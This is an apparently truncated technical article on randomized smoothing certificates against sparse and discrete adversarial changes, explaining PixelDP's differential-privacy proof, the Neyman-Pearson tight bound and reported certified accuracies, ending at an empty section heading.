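# Randomized smoothing certificates for discrete and sparse input changes

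## What a smoothed classifier is and what a certificate promises

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable under small changes to the input. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of those copies, so it can change each class's share of the vote only by a limited amount. If the leading class is far enough ahead, a short calculation shows that no input change of a given size can change the winning class. The best-known version handles small changes spread over a whole image. Changes that affect only a few places, but by any amount, require different noise and different mathematics.

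Changes of this second kind can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that can set a few pixels of a photograph to any colour. The test photographs come from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, and have 50,176 pixels each. The network classifies 17.2% of them correctly when the attack may change 20 pixels, and 3.3% when it may change 50. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, changing five pixels reduces a standard network's accuracy to 6.0%. In text, an attacker can swap a few words of a message until a filter lets it through. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) studies safety filters under attacks on tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads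 as single units.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model's answer changes. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, which here is any change to at most k pixels or at most k tokens.

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show that it will withstand stronger ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had been tested this way. Checking every possible change is also infeasible. An ImageNet photograph holds 224 × 224 × 3 colour values, each with 255 alternatives, so there are about 38 million ways to change one value and roughly 740 trillion ways to change two. A certificate instead proves that no change within the threat model alters the classifier's answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*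 (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified answer is stable throughout the threat model, while an uncertified answer may or may not be stable.

### Measuring the attacker's change

Most threat models allow every change up to some distance, and four distances are in common use. If an attacker changes the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the four coordinates change by 0.6, 0, −0.8 and 0.

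- The l0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ: 2.
- The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences: 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.
- The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of squares: √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.
- The l-infinity distance is the largest single difference: 0.8.

A change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 coordinates also has an l2 distance of 1, but its l0 distance is 10,000 and its l-infinity distance is only 0.01. Cohen and colleagues give an example for images whose colour values run from 0 to 255. An l2 limit of 1.0, measured after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, allows one value to change by 255, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

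The l0 distance ignores the size of each change. If the attacker had moved the two coordinates only slightly, the distance would still be 2, so an l0 attacker gains nothing by keeping changes small. (This also means l0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every difference doesn't change it.) Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give a sticker in a self-driving car's field of view as an example of an l0 attack, and a change in lighting as an example of the spread-out kind. l0 is also the natural choice for words or categories, since there is no obvious number for how far "refund" is from "invoice".

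An l0 count depends on the unit, and papers use different units. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a pixel once however many of its channels change, as does the 2026 pixel attack described above. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, treat an ImageNet photograph as 150,528 separate coordinates, so changing one pixel can count as three changes.

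The unit of change matters when comparing results. For the median ImageNet photograph, Lee and colleagues' method guarantees stability against one changed coordinate, meaning one channel of one pixel. Levine and Feizi report that theirs guarantees stability against changes to every channel of 16 pixels. On colour images, a guarantee against r channel changes covers only r/3 whole pixels, rounded down, while a guarantee against r pixel changes also covers any r channel changes. On greyscale images the two counts agree. For other inputs, the unit may be a field in a table, a bit in a molecule's fingerprint, or a token in a sequence of fixed length.

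### The smoothed classifier

The construction starts from an ordinary model f, the base classifier. The defender chooses a noise distribution, and the smoothed classifier g is defined by

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(noisy copy of x) = c].

The vote share, written p, is this probability for the leading class. Lecuyer and colleagues average the model's numerical scores over the noise instead of counting votes. The idea is the same because a vote is a score that can only be 0 or 1.

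g can be stable even when f is not, because inputs that are close relative to the noise have similar distributions of noisy copies. Suppose the distributions for x and x′ coincide except for a tenth of the probability. Then any base classifier's vote shares at x and x′ differ by at most 0.1. If f returns "stop sign" on 75% of the copies of x, it must do so on at least 65% of the copies of x′. That is still a majority, so g gives the same answer at both. Sharper bounds compare how probable each noisy copy is under the two inputs, but they also depend on f only through p. The certified radius at x is the largest distance for which the bound guarantees that the leading class still wins.

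The argument does not depend on f's internal structure, so the method works for large networks that other proof techniques cannot handle. But f must classify noisy copies well, and an ordinary model usually does not, so developers train the base classifier on noisy inputs. Lecuyer and colleagues found that training without noise brought certified accuracy close to zero.

The attacker and the defender both alter the input. The attacker first makes one deliberate change, as damaging as the threat model permits. The defender then draws many random noisy copies of the input it receives. In the setting of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the clean input, but not the noise, because the defender draws new noise for every query.

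The noise is also far larger than the change it guards against. To certify an l2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues did best with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on every colour value. Over an image's 150,528 values, this noise typically has an l2 length of about 194. Similarly, to certify against l0 changes, the defender may randomize most of the coordinates to rule out an attack on a few.

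In use, the defender must compute the certificate on the input that arrives, which an attacker may have already changed. The certificate can still cover the clean original because the distances above are symmetric. If the arriving input has a certified radius of 5 and the attacker changed at most 5 coordinates, the original lies within that radius and would have received the same answer.

### Estimating the vote share

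Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The usual procedure, from Cohen and colleagues, first draws a small sample, 100 noisy copies in their experiments, only to guess the leading class. It then draws a second, independent sample of 100,000 copies to measure how often f returns that class. Reusing the first sample would bias the estimate upwards, because the most common class in a sample tends to be overrepresented there by chance.

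The second count gives only an estimate of the vote share p, but a proof requires a lower bound. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose f returned the class K times out of N, and fix a small failure probability α. The bound is the vote share at which a count of K or more would have probability exactly α. At any smaller share, such a count would be even less likely. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to image fingerprints, gives the bound in closed form as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1, or zero if K is zero. This bound can safely replace p because a lower vote share can only shrink the certified radius.

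With α = 0.001, 60 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of about 0.44, which is too low to establish a majority. With 60,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.595. When all N votes agree, the bound is α^(1/N), which is about 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000. The bound never reaches 1, so each combination of noise and sample size has a largest radius it can certify, however good the model is.

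The theorem that turns p into a radius holds with certainty, but the sampling used to estimate p can fail. At 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001), the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not stable. This chance comes from unlucky draws of noise, and it does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. It applies to each input separately, so a run over 10,000 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can raise the odds of a false certificate only by submitting the same input many times or by taking control of the source of randomness.

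The certificate applies to the ideal g, which uses exact probabilities, but a working system has to estimate g's answer. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the top two classes are too close to separate. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer but may be able to push the vote near a tie and force abstentions.

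Sampling is also the slowest part of the method. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Later work often uses fewer copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for instance, uses 10,000. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a strictly better version of the Clopper-Pearson interval and a way to stop sampling as soon as there is enough evidence. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certification step with a test that needs only one run of the model. In their ImageNet experiment, at a small l2 radius, the test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full procedure. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits the rate of wrong approvals on average over future inputs and no longer covers each input individually.

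### Certified accuracy

A classifier that answers "dog" to every input has an unlimited certified radius, so a large radius doesn't show that a classifier is accurate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. No attack within distance r, including one not yet invented, can push g's accuracy on those inputs below this share. Published figures are approximations because the radii come from sampling, but they are very close when α is small. The 3.3% accuracy for 50 changed pixels is an upper bound for a model without smoothing, since a stronger attack could only lower it.

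On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise level for each radius. Larger radii needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% at the lowest of these noise levels to 44% at the highest.

An l2 certificate also implies an l0 certificate, but a weak one. If coordinates lie between 0 and 1, changing r of them moves the input by an l2 distance of at most √r, so an l2 radius of 2.0 covers changes to only about four colour values out of 150,528. Lee and colleagues used this conversion as their baseline.

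### Three lines of work

Lecuyer and colleagues' system, PixelDP, came first. Its proof uses differential privacy, which bounds how much a small change to the input can shift a randomized algorithm's output distribution. Lecuyer and colleagues introduce the idea with an attacker who changes a few pixels, but PixelDP uses Laplace and Gaussian noise, and the defences they built and evaluated in detail are for l1 and l2. Lee and colleagues treat l0 directly. Their noise keeps each coordinate with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen at random. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) seek a general theory and cover many kinds of continuous noise, but they state in a footnote that the l0 attacker "does not fall within our framework".

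| Line of work | Noise | Threat model | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | Laplace or Gaussian, added to the input or to an early layer | l1 and l2; only weak results for l-infinity | Differential privacy |
| Lee and colleagues | Discrete: keep each coordinate or replace it at random | l0 | Likelihood ratios |
| Yang and colleagues | Continuous, added to the input, in many shapes | l1, l2 and l-infinity; l0 excluded | Level set and differential methods |

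## PixelDP: robustness from differential privacy

Differential privacy comes from the study of databases. If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have diabetes, someone who knows every other patient's diagnosis can work out the last one's. If the hospital adds random noise to the count first, the published number is almost as likely with that patient's record as without it, so it reveals very little about any one person. Similarly, the output of a classifier that resists sparse attacks should hardly depend on any one pixel. Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to use this similarity to prove robustness, and they built PixelDP on that proof.

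### The definition, with pixels as records

A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ at distance at most 1 and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output with probability 0.50 on one database has a probability between 0.452 and 0.553 on every neighbouring database. Both limits follow from the same inequality, because it still holds when x and x′ are swapped. The δ term allows for rare outputs whose probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

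In the standard definition, the distance between two databases is the number of records in which they differ, called the Hamming or l0 distance. The definition also works with other distances, including l1 and l2.

PixelDP treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. The randomized algorithm is the classifier with noise added, and its outputs are the class scores. PixelDP does not keep the training data private. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* and build a system with one guarantee for the training records and another for the pixels of each new input.

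### From privacy to a certificate

The definition limits the probabilities of outputs, while a smoothed classifier compares averages. A short lemma connects the two. Suppose A(x) is a random score between 0 and 1, and write E[A(x)] for its average over the noise. The average of such a score equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds each threshold t:

E[A(x)] = ∫ Pr[A(x) > t] dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

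For each t, the scores above t form a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to them. Integrating that inequality over t gives

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

If the scores are votes, their average is the vote share. The lemma is then the definition of differential privacy applied to the outcome "f returns this class", so the integral is unnecessary.

Now let p be the leading class's average score at x, and q the runner-up's. An attacker who moves the input to x′ wants to lower the first and raise the second. By the lemma, the leading class keeps at least (p − δ)/e^ε. With x and x′ exchanged, the lemma also shows that no other class can rise above e^ε · q + δ. The leading class therefore still wins whenever the first of these numbers is larger than the second, which rearranges to

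p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

This is PixelDP's robustness condition. The factor e^ε appears twice because the proof allows separately for the worst possible fall in p and the worst possible rise in q. The condition covers every x′ within distance 1, but checking it requires only the scores at x.

Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. At those values, e^(2ε) is about 7.39 and the δ term adds about 0.19. With only two classes, the top-scoring class therefore needs an average score above 0.903.

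In PixelDP, scores lie between 0 and 1, so the rare outputs that δ allows for can shift an average score by at most δ. The condition already subtracts that amount, so δ is not a failure probability here, although privacy researchers often read it as one. A certificate can be wrong only because of sampling error in the estimates of p and q.

### Why the rest of the network doesn't matter

Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm is also differentially private, with the same ε and δ. This is the post-processing property. To prove it, let h be the later computation, S a set of final outputs, and T the set of intermediate outputs that h maps into S. The final output is in S exactly when the intermediate output is in T, so the inequality for T is also the inequality for S.

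A designer therefore has to prove privacy only at the point where the noise enters, regardless of the later layers. Earlier certified defences depended on details such as the type of activation function, and researchers had evaluated them only on small networks. PixelDP's proof applied to Inception-v3, a large image classifier from Google, without any analysis of its layers.

A second property, group privacy, extends the guarantee to larger attacks. If a step of size 1 changes probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, two such steps change them by at most e^(2ε). For a fixed amount of noise, ε grows in proportion to the size of the attack. (When δ is above zero, the additive terms also accumulate along the chain. For Gaussian noise, PixelDP avoids this by recomputing ε from the noise formula for the larger attack.)

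### The noise layer

Write the network as a function g, which comes before the noise, followed by a function h. PixelDP computes h(g(x) + Z), where Z is fresh random noise on every run. The amount of noise needed depends on how much g can magnify a small change to its input. The sensitivity Δ measures this as the largest possible value of

(distance between g(x) and g(x′)) / (distance between x and x′).

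The distance in the denominator is the attacker's, for example l1 or l2. The distance in the numerator depends on the noise: l1 for Laplace noise and l2 for Gaussian noise. To protect against attacks of size L, PixelDP uses one of two standard recipes:

- Laplace noise of scale b = ΔL/ε on each output of g gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy.
- Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ΔL/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for ε up to 1.

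The Laplace recipe follows from the shape of the distribution, whose density at a distance z from the centre is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). Moving the centre by s therefore changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^(|s|/b). Each coordinate has independent noise, so the factors multiply and the exponents add up to the total shift divided by b. The total shift is the l1 distance, which is why Laplace noise suits l1 attacks. A Gaussian density falls off faster, and the ratio between two shifted Gaussians has no upper limit far from the centre. The δ term accounts for those rare, distant values.

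Lecuyer and colleagues consider four places for the noise. If it is added to the image itself, g leaves its input unchanged, so the sensitivity is 1. After the first layer, which is usually linear, the sensitivity is a norm of the weight matrix. For l1 attacks and Laplace noise, this is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and for l2 attacks and Gaussian noise, it is the largest singular value. Deeper in the network, multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers gives a bound, but the bound gets looser with every layer. Batch normalization, a rescaling step common in image networks, doesn't seem to allow such a bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early. They also rule out skip connections around the noise layer, since these would carry noise-free information to later layers.

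The fourth place for the noise layer is inside a separate autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The designer trains a small autoencoder with this layer and puts it in front of an existing classifier. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the combined model keeps the autoencoder's guarantee. Only the autoencoder needs training from scratch, and the classifier needs some fine-tuning on the autoencoder's output.

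Training uses the original loss function and optimizer, with one draw of noise per example. But if the noise comes after a trainable layer, ordinary training will enlarge that layer's weights until the noise is small by comparison, which raises the sensitivity and voids the guarantee. PixelDP prevents this by holding the sensitivity fixed, either by rescaling the rows or columns of the weight matrix or, for l2, by correcting the matrix after each training step. On CIFAR-10, these additions lengthened a training step by about 1.5%.

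### Finding the largest certifiable attack

At prediction time, PixelDP runs the network many times and averages the scores. It then puts an error margin around each average, using the lower end for the leading class and the upper end for the others. One choice of margin is Hoeffding's inequality, which for n runs, K classes and confidence η gives

√( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) ).

With ten classes, 300 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.10 on each side. K appears in the formula because the margins must hold for all classes at once. Levine and Feizi, who derive a condition of the same two-sided form for l0 attacks, note that this requirement can increase estimation error when there are many classes.

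Lecuyer and colleagues used the network's numerical scores in their main experiments, but they also tried counting votes. Voting gave higher certified accuracy, partly because it moves the averages further apart and partly because it allows the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound. Accuracy under actual attacks was slightly lower with voting.

Answering the same database query 300 times reveals more than answering it once, so differential privacy counts each answer toward the total privacy loss. PixelDP does not need to add up the loss over its 300 runs, because its proof requires only that a single run be private. It averages the runs only to estimate the true average score.

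PixelDP then finds the certified radius by holding the noise level fixed and increasing the hypothetical attack size L, which raises ε, until the robustness condition fails.

For Laplace noise the answer has a simple formula. Suppose there are two classes, the noise has scale b on every pixel value, and the leading class has a vote share of 0.9. The noise is on the image, so Δ = 1 and ε = L/b. With δ = 0, the condition is

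0.9 > e^(2L/b) · 0.1, so L < (b/2) · ln 9 ≈ 1.10b.

Any attack with an l1 size below 1.10b leaves the answer unchanged. For a vote share p, the radius is (b/2) · ln(p/(1 − p)). In practice, a lower confidence bound replaces p. If f returns the leading class on 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897, and the radius shrinks to 1.08b.

At the edge of this radius, e^ε equals 3, so the proof allows the leading class to fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and the other class to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The two vote shares must add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.3. The true radius must therefore be larger, and later proofs certified it.

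For Gaussian noise, the search also covers δ. A larger δ permits a larger attack at the same ε but makes the condition harder to meet. With the same vote share of 0.9, the best compromise is near ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.065, which gives an l2 radius of about 0.39σ.

### Results

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets. For ImageNet, they put a noisy autoencoder in front of a pre-trained Inception-v3 network. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from Google Street View, they trained a residual network with noise after its first layer. The table gives accuracy without an attack for networks with noise set for l2 attacks of size L.

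| Noise set for | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| L = 0.1 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 93.1% |
| L = 0.3 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 79.6% |
| L = 1.0 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 28.2% |

The PixelDP paper summarizes its results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as 60% certified accuracy for l2 attacks up to 0.1. Ordinary accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. More exactly, the ImageNet network built for L = 0.1 had 59% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.09, and the one built for L = 0.3 had 40% at 0.2.

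These were the first certificates for networks and images of that size, but the radii are tiny. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an l2 attack of size 0.1 can change a single colour value by only about 25 of its 255 steps. About a year later, Cohen and colleagues used a tighter proof to reach 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

The networks withstood much larger attacks than the proof could certify. Under a strong optimization attack of l2 size 0.5, undefended Inception-v3 fell to 11% accuracy on ImageNet, while the PixelDP version built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. A stronger attack might have done more damage, so this result alone can't show how much of the gap between certified and observed robustness came from the proof being too conservative.

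On SVHN, Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with an earlier certified defence by Wong and Kolter. Without an attack, PixelDP's accuracy was 93.1% and the other defence's was 79.6%. Under l2 attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP stayed above 55% while the other defence fell below 20%. The comparison favours PixelDP because Wong and Kolter designed their defence for l-infinity attacks and their method could only handle a much smaller network. Under l-infinity attacks larger than 0.015, Wong and Kolter's defence was more accurate, and at size 0.03 it had 32.7% accuracy while PixelDP had 22.8%.

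A running system can also use certificates by acting only on certified predictions and passing the rest to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified l2 radius above 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. Certifying a prediction typically took about 300 runs of the network and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. For predictions without a certificate, 25 runs were enough.

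### What PixelDP offers against l0 attacks

The definition of differential privacy fits l0 attacks well, since its standard form counts changed records, but PixelDP's noise is not designed for them. Lecuyer and colleagues give no noise mechanism for l0 and report no l0 experiment. They come closest when they remark that PixelDP applies wherever one can bound the effect of an input change, and give "a change of class for categorical attributes" as one example.

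Laplace and Gaussian noise hide a change only if it is small compared with the noise. If pixel values were unbounded, an attacker could change one pixel by so much that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. When values lie between 0 and 1, however, changing r of them moves the input by an l1 distance of at most r. An l1 radius of R therefore guarantees stability against changes to any ⌊R⌋ values, where each channel of a colour pixel counts as one value.

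This conversion is valid but requires a lot of noise. In the worked example, with a vote share of 0.9, covering five changed values requires 1.10b to be above 5, so b must be about 4.6. The noise on every value then has a standard deviation of 6.4, more than six times the range from black to white. Five changed values move the input by an l2 distance of at most √5, which PixelDP's Gaussian radius reaches with a slightly smaller standard deviation of about 5.7. For 100 changed values, the required standard deviations are about 129 for Laplace noise and 26 for Gaussian noise. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.5 to certify an l2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet.

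PixelDP's published l1 radii are far too small to certify even one changed value. On CIFAR-10, with noise set for l1 attacks of size 0.1, the largest certified radius was 0.22 with Laplace noise and 0.19 with Gaussian noise, both of which the conversion rounds down to zero.

Much of this noise provides protection that a defender against l0 attacks doesn't need. An l1 radius of 5 covers complete changes to any five values, but it also covers every way of spreading a total change of 5 over the whole image.

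Words and categories have no natural numerical values, so the conversion must first assign them. One option is to represent each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Swapping one word then changes two entries by 1 each, so an l1 radius of R covers only R/2 swaps. Privacy researchers also have noise designed for discrete values, such as randomized response, in which a survey respondent flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. Lee and colleagues use this kind of noise for their l0 certificate. WordDP is more closely related to PixelDP. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes it as treating a sentence as the database and its words as the records.

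### Later uses of the privacy argument

Researchers soon replaced PixelDP's proof with sharper ones based on hypothesis testing, the statistical theory of telling two distributions apart. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) attribute PixelDP's weaker result to the (ε, δ) definition of differential privacy. They use f-differential privacy instead, which replaces the two numbers with a curve. If an observer sees one noisy output and has to decide whether it came from x or x′, the curve gives a lower limit on the observer's rate of misses for each rate of false alarms. With this definition, the PixelDP argument yields exactly the radius that Cohen and colleagues had proved for Gaussian noise.

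The privacy view also brings composition, a set of rules for combining several noisy computations on the same input. Phan and colleagues had already used a simpler composition rule to combine noise on the input with noise in a hidden layer. Lyu and colleagues show that several Gaussian steps with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the same guarantee as one step whose σ satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

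This holds even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Their classifier, which defends against l-infinity attacks, first uses a very noisy version of the image to decide which parts matter. It then masks the rest, which lets it use a less noisy version in the second step. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the approach to training. It treats training and prediction as one randomized procedure, adding noise both to the training steps and to the input at prediction time. The certificate can cover attacks that alter both the training data and the input, such as backdoor attacks, in which altered training examples teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger.

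## The tightest guarantee that vote shares allow

At the edge of PixelDP's radius in the two-class example, the proof allows both classes a vote share of 0.3, which no classifier can have. Lee and colleagues avoid such impossible cases by searching over classifiers themselves. Suppose f returns the leading class c on a share p of the noisy copies of x. Many other classifiers have the same vote share at x. The lowest share that any of them has at the attacked input x′ is a lower bound for f, since f is one of the candidates:

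ρ(p) = the minimum of Pr[h(noisy copy of x′) = c] over all classifiers h with Pr[h(noisy copy of x) = c] = p.

### Filling regions in order of likelihood ratio

The search covers every possible classifier, but it reduces to a short list of numbers, one for each constant-ratio region. Every noisy copy in such a region is η times as probable under x as under x′. Within a region, exchanging some of the copies that h assigns to c for others with the same total probability leaves both vote shares unchanged, so only the total matters. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, write the problem as a linear program with one variable per region, the fraction of the region that h assigns to c.

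A vote share of 0.01 at x that comes from a region with ratio η brings a share of 0.01/η at x′. The worst-case classifier therefore takes its votes from the regions with the highest ratios. To find it, sort the regions from the highest ratio to the lowest and assign each one to c until the total probability under x reaches p. The last region usually needs only a part. Lee and colleagues' Lemma 2 gives the result:

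ρ(p) = (probability of the full regions under x′) + (the part of p still to fill) / (ratio of the last region).

Here is an example with three regions.

| Region | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

If p = 0.9, regions A and B account for 0.8. The remaining 0.1 comes from C, where the probability is three times as high at x′. The bound is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, so c keeps its majority. The two distributions differ in 0.4 of their probability, so an argument from overlap alone guarantees c only 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is not a majority.

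The proof is an exchange argument. Any other classifier with the same p must assign less of the full regions to c and more of the later ones. Each bit of vote share moved goes to a region with an equal or lower ratio, so the move adds at least as much vote share at x′ as it removes.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma and Gaussian noise

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the same problem in 1933, in the theory of hypothesis testing, where a test must decide which of two distributions produced a sample. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test with the fewest misses at a fixed false-alarm rate compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. In smoothing, the sample is a noisy copy, and the two distributions are those of the noisy copies of x and x′. The answer c counts as deciding that the copy came from x, and any other answer counts as deciding that it came from x′. The false-alarm rate is then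 1 − p. The miss rate is the share of c at x′, so the worst-case classifier, which minimizes that share, is the best test for telling the two inputs apart.

Cohen and colleagues applied the lemma to Gaussian noise. There the likelihood ratio depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the attack, so the regions are infinitely thin slices perpendicular to that direction. Filling them in order, starting on the side away from x′, produces a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attack. If the attack has l2 length r and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the bound is

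ρ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The guaranteed vote share is above one half exactly when r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). At p = 0.9, the certified radius is 1.28σ, more than three times PixelDP's 0.39σ for the same noise and votes.

The sharper proof also improves the conversion from l2 to l0. Covering five changed values at p = 0.9 now requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 1.74, compared with 5.7 under PixelDP's proof. Covering 100 requires 7.8, compared with 26. Both new standard deviations are larger than the range from black to white.

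### From one attacked input to all of them

ρ(p) is a pointwise certificate, meaning that it applies to a single input x′. A regional certificate is the lowest pointwise certificate over all the inputs that the threat model allows. The answer is certified if this lowest value is above one half. Computing it requires finding the worst x′, except with Gaussian noise, where the pointwise bound depends only on the attack's l2 length.

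Lee and colleagues illustrate both steps with uniform noise, which shifts each of d coordinates by a random amount between −γ and γ. The noisy copies of x fill a cube of width 2γ around x, and those of x′ fill an equal cube around x′. This gives four regions:

- Copies that only x can produce have an infinite ratio.
- Copies that both inputs can produce have a ratio of 1.
- Copies that only x′ can produce have a ratio of 0.
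- Points outside both cubes have probability zero and don't matter.

The worst-case classifier first assigns c to the copies that only x can produce, because those votes add nothing to c's probability at x′. Let u be the probability of drawing such a copy from x. The pointwise certificate is p − u, or zero if u is larger than p. The class c keeps its majority if u < p − 0.5.

The regional certificate depends on the largest u within the threat model. If the attacker moves each coordinate i by δᵢ, the fraction of volume that the cubes share is the product of the factors 1 − δᵢ/(2γ). For a given l1 distance r, this product is smallest when the whole change falls on one coordinate, so u = r/(2γ) and the certified radius is γ(2p − 1). For l-infinity, the worst attack moves every coordinate by r, and the radius is 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)). At p = 0.9, the l1 radius is 0.8γ, while the l-infinity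 radius for an ImageNet photograph is only about 0.000007γ.

The same pointwise formula yields an l0 certificate if values lie between 0 and 1. When γ is at least one half, changing k values leaves an overlap of at least (1 − 1/(2γ))^k, so the answer is stable if this bound exceeds 1.5 − p. Certifying five changed values at p = 0.9 requires a γ of about 5.15, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.0.

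Lee and colleagues present the uniform example as a warm-up and call its radius inadequate. Even if p is 1, the l1 radius is at most γ. At that distance, half of the cube around x′ can lie outside the cube around x, and the votes at x give no information about f in that half.

### What "tight" means

These certificates are tight, meaning that the bound is exact for some base classifier with vote share p at x. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any attack longer than their radius, some base classifier with the observed vote shares would give a different answer. Proving a larger radius therefore requires more information about f.

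The actual network may be far more robust than the worst-case classifier. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case with a single input coordinate and noise of standard deviation 1. The base classifier outputs "B" between −t and t and "A" everywhere else. With t = 0.61, "A" wins 54% of the votes at zero, so the certified radius is 0.1. Moving the input in either direction only increases the share of "A", so no attack of any size can change the result. A suitable choice of t makes the certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius remains infinite. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, the Gaussian certificate equals the true distance to the boundary.

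Neural networks fall somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radius R. They succeeded on 17% of the images with perturbations of size up to 1.5R, and on 53% with perturbations up to 2R. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

For small l0 distances, it is possible to check every attack. Lee and colleagues did this on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with each pixel reduced to black or white. With one changed pixel, 95.4% of the test images were classified correctly under every attack, and the certificate covered 92.1%. With two changed pixels, these fell to 92.6% and 77.4%. The gap widened quickly because the certificate has to hold for every possible classifier. For smoothed decision trees, Lee and colleagues could compute the worst case exactly. On molecule data, the exact lowest vote share differed from the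 general bound by an average of 0.358 for one changed bit and 0.402 for two.

Extra information about f can shrink these gaps. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), for example, measures the vote share under several noise distributions at certification time, although the deployed classifier uses only one. It then uses a generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma to find the worst classifier that agrees with all the measurements. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, also enlarge the certified region without changing the noise. Both results are consistent with tightness, which holds only when p is all the defender knows about f.

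### Using the runner-up's share

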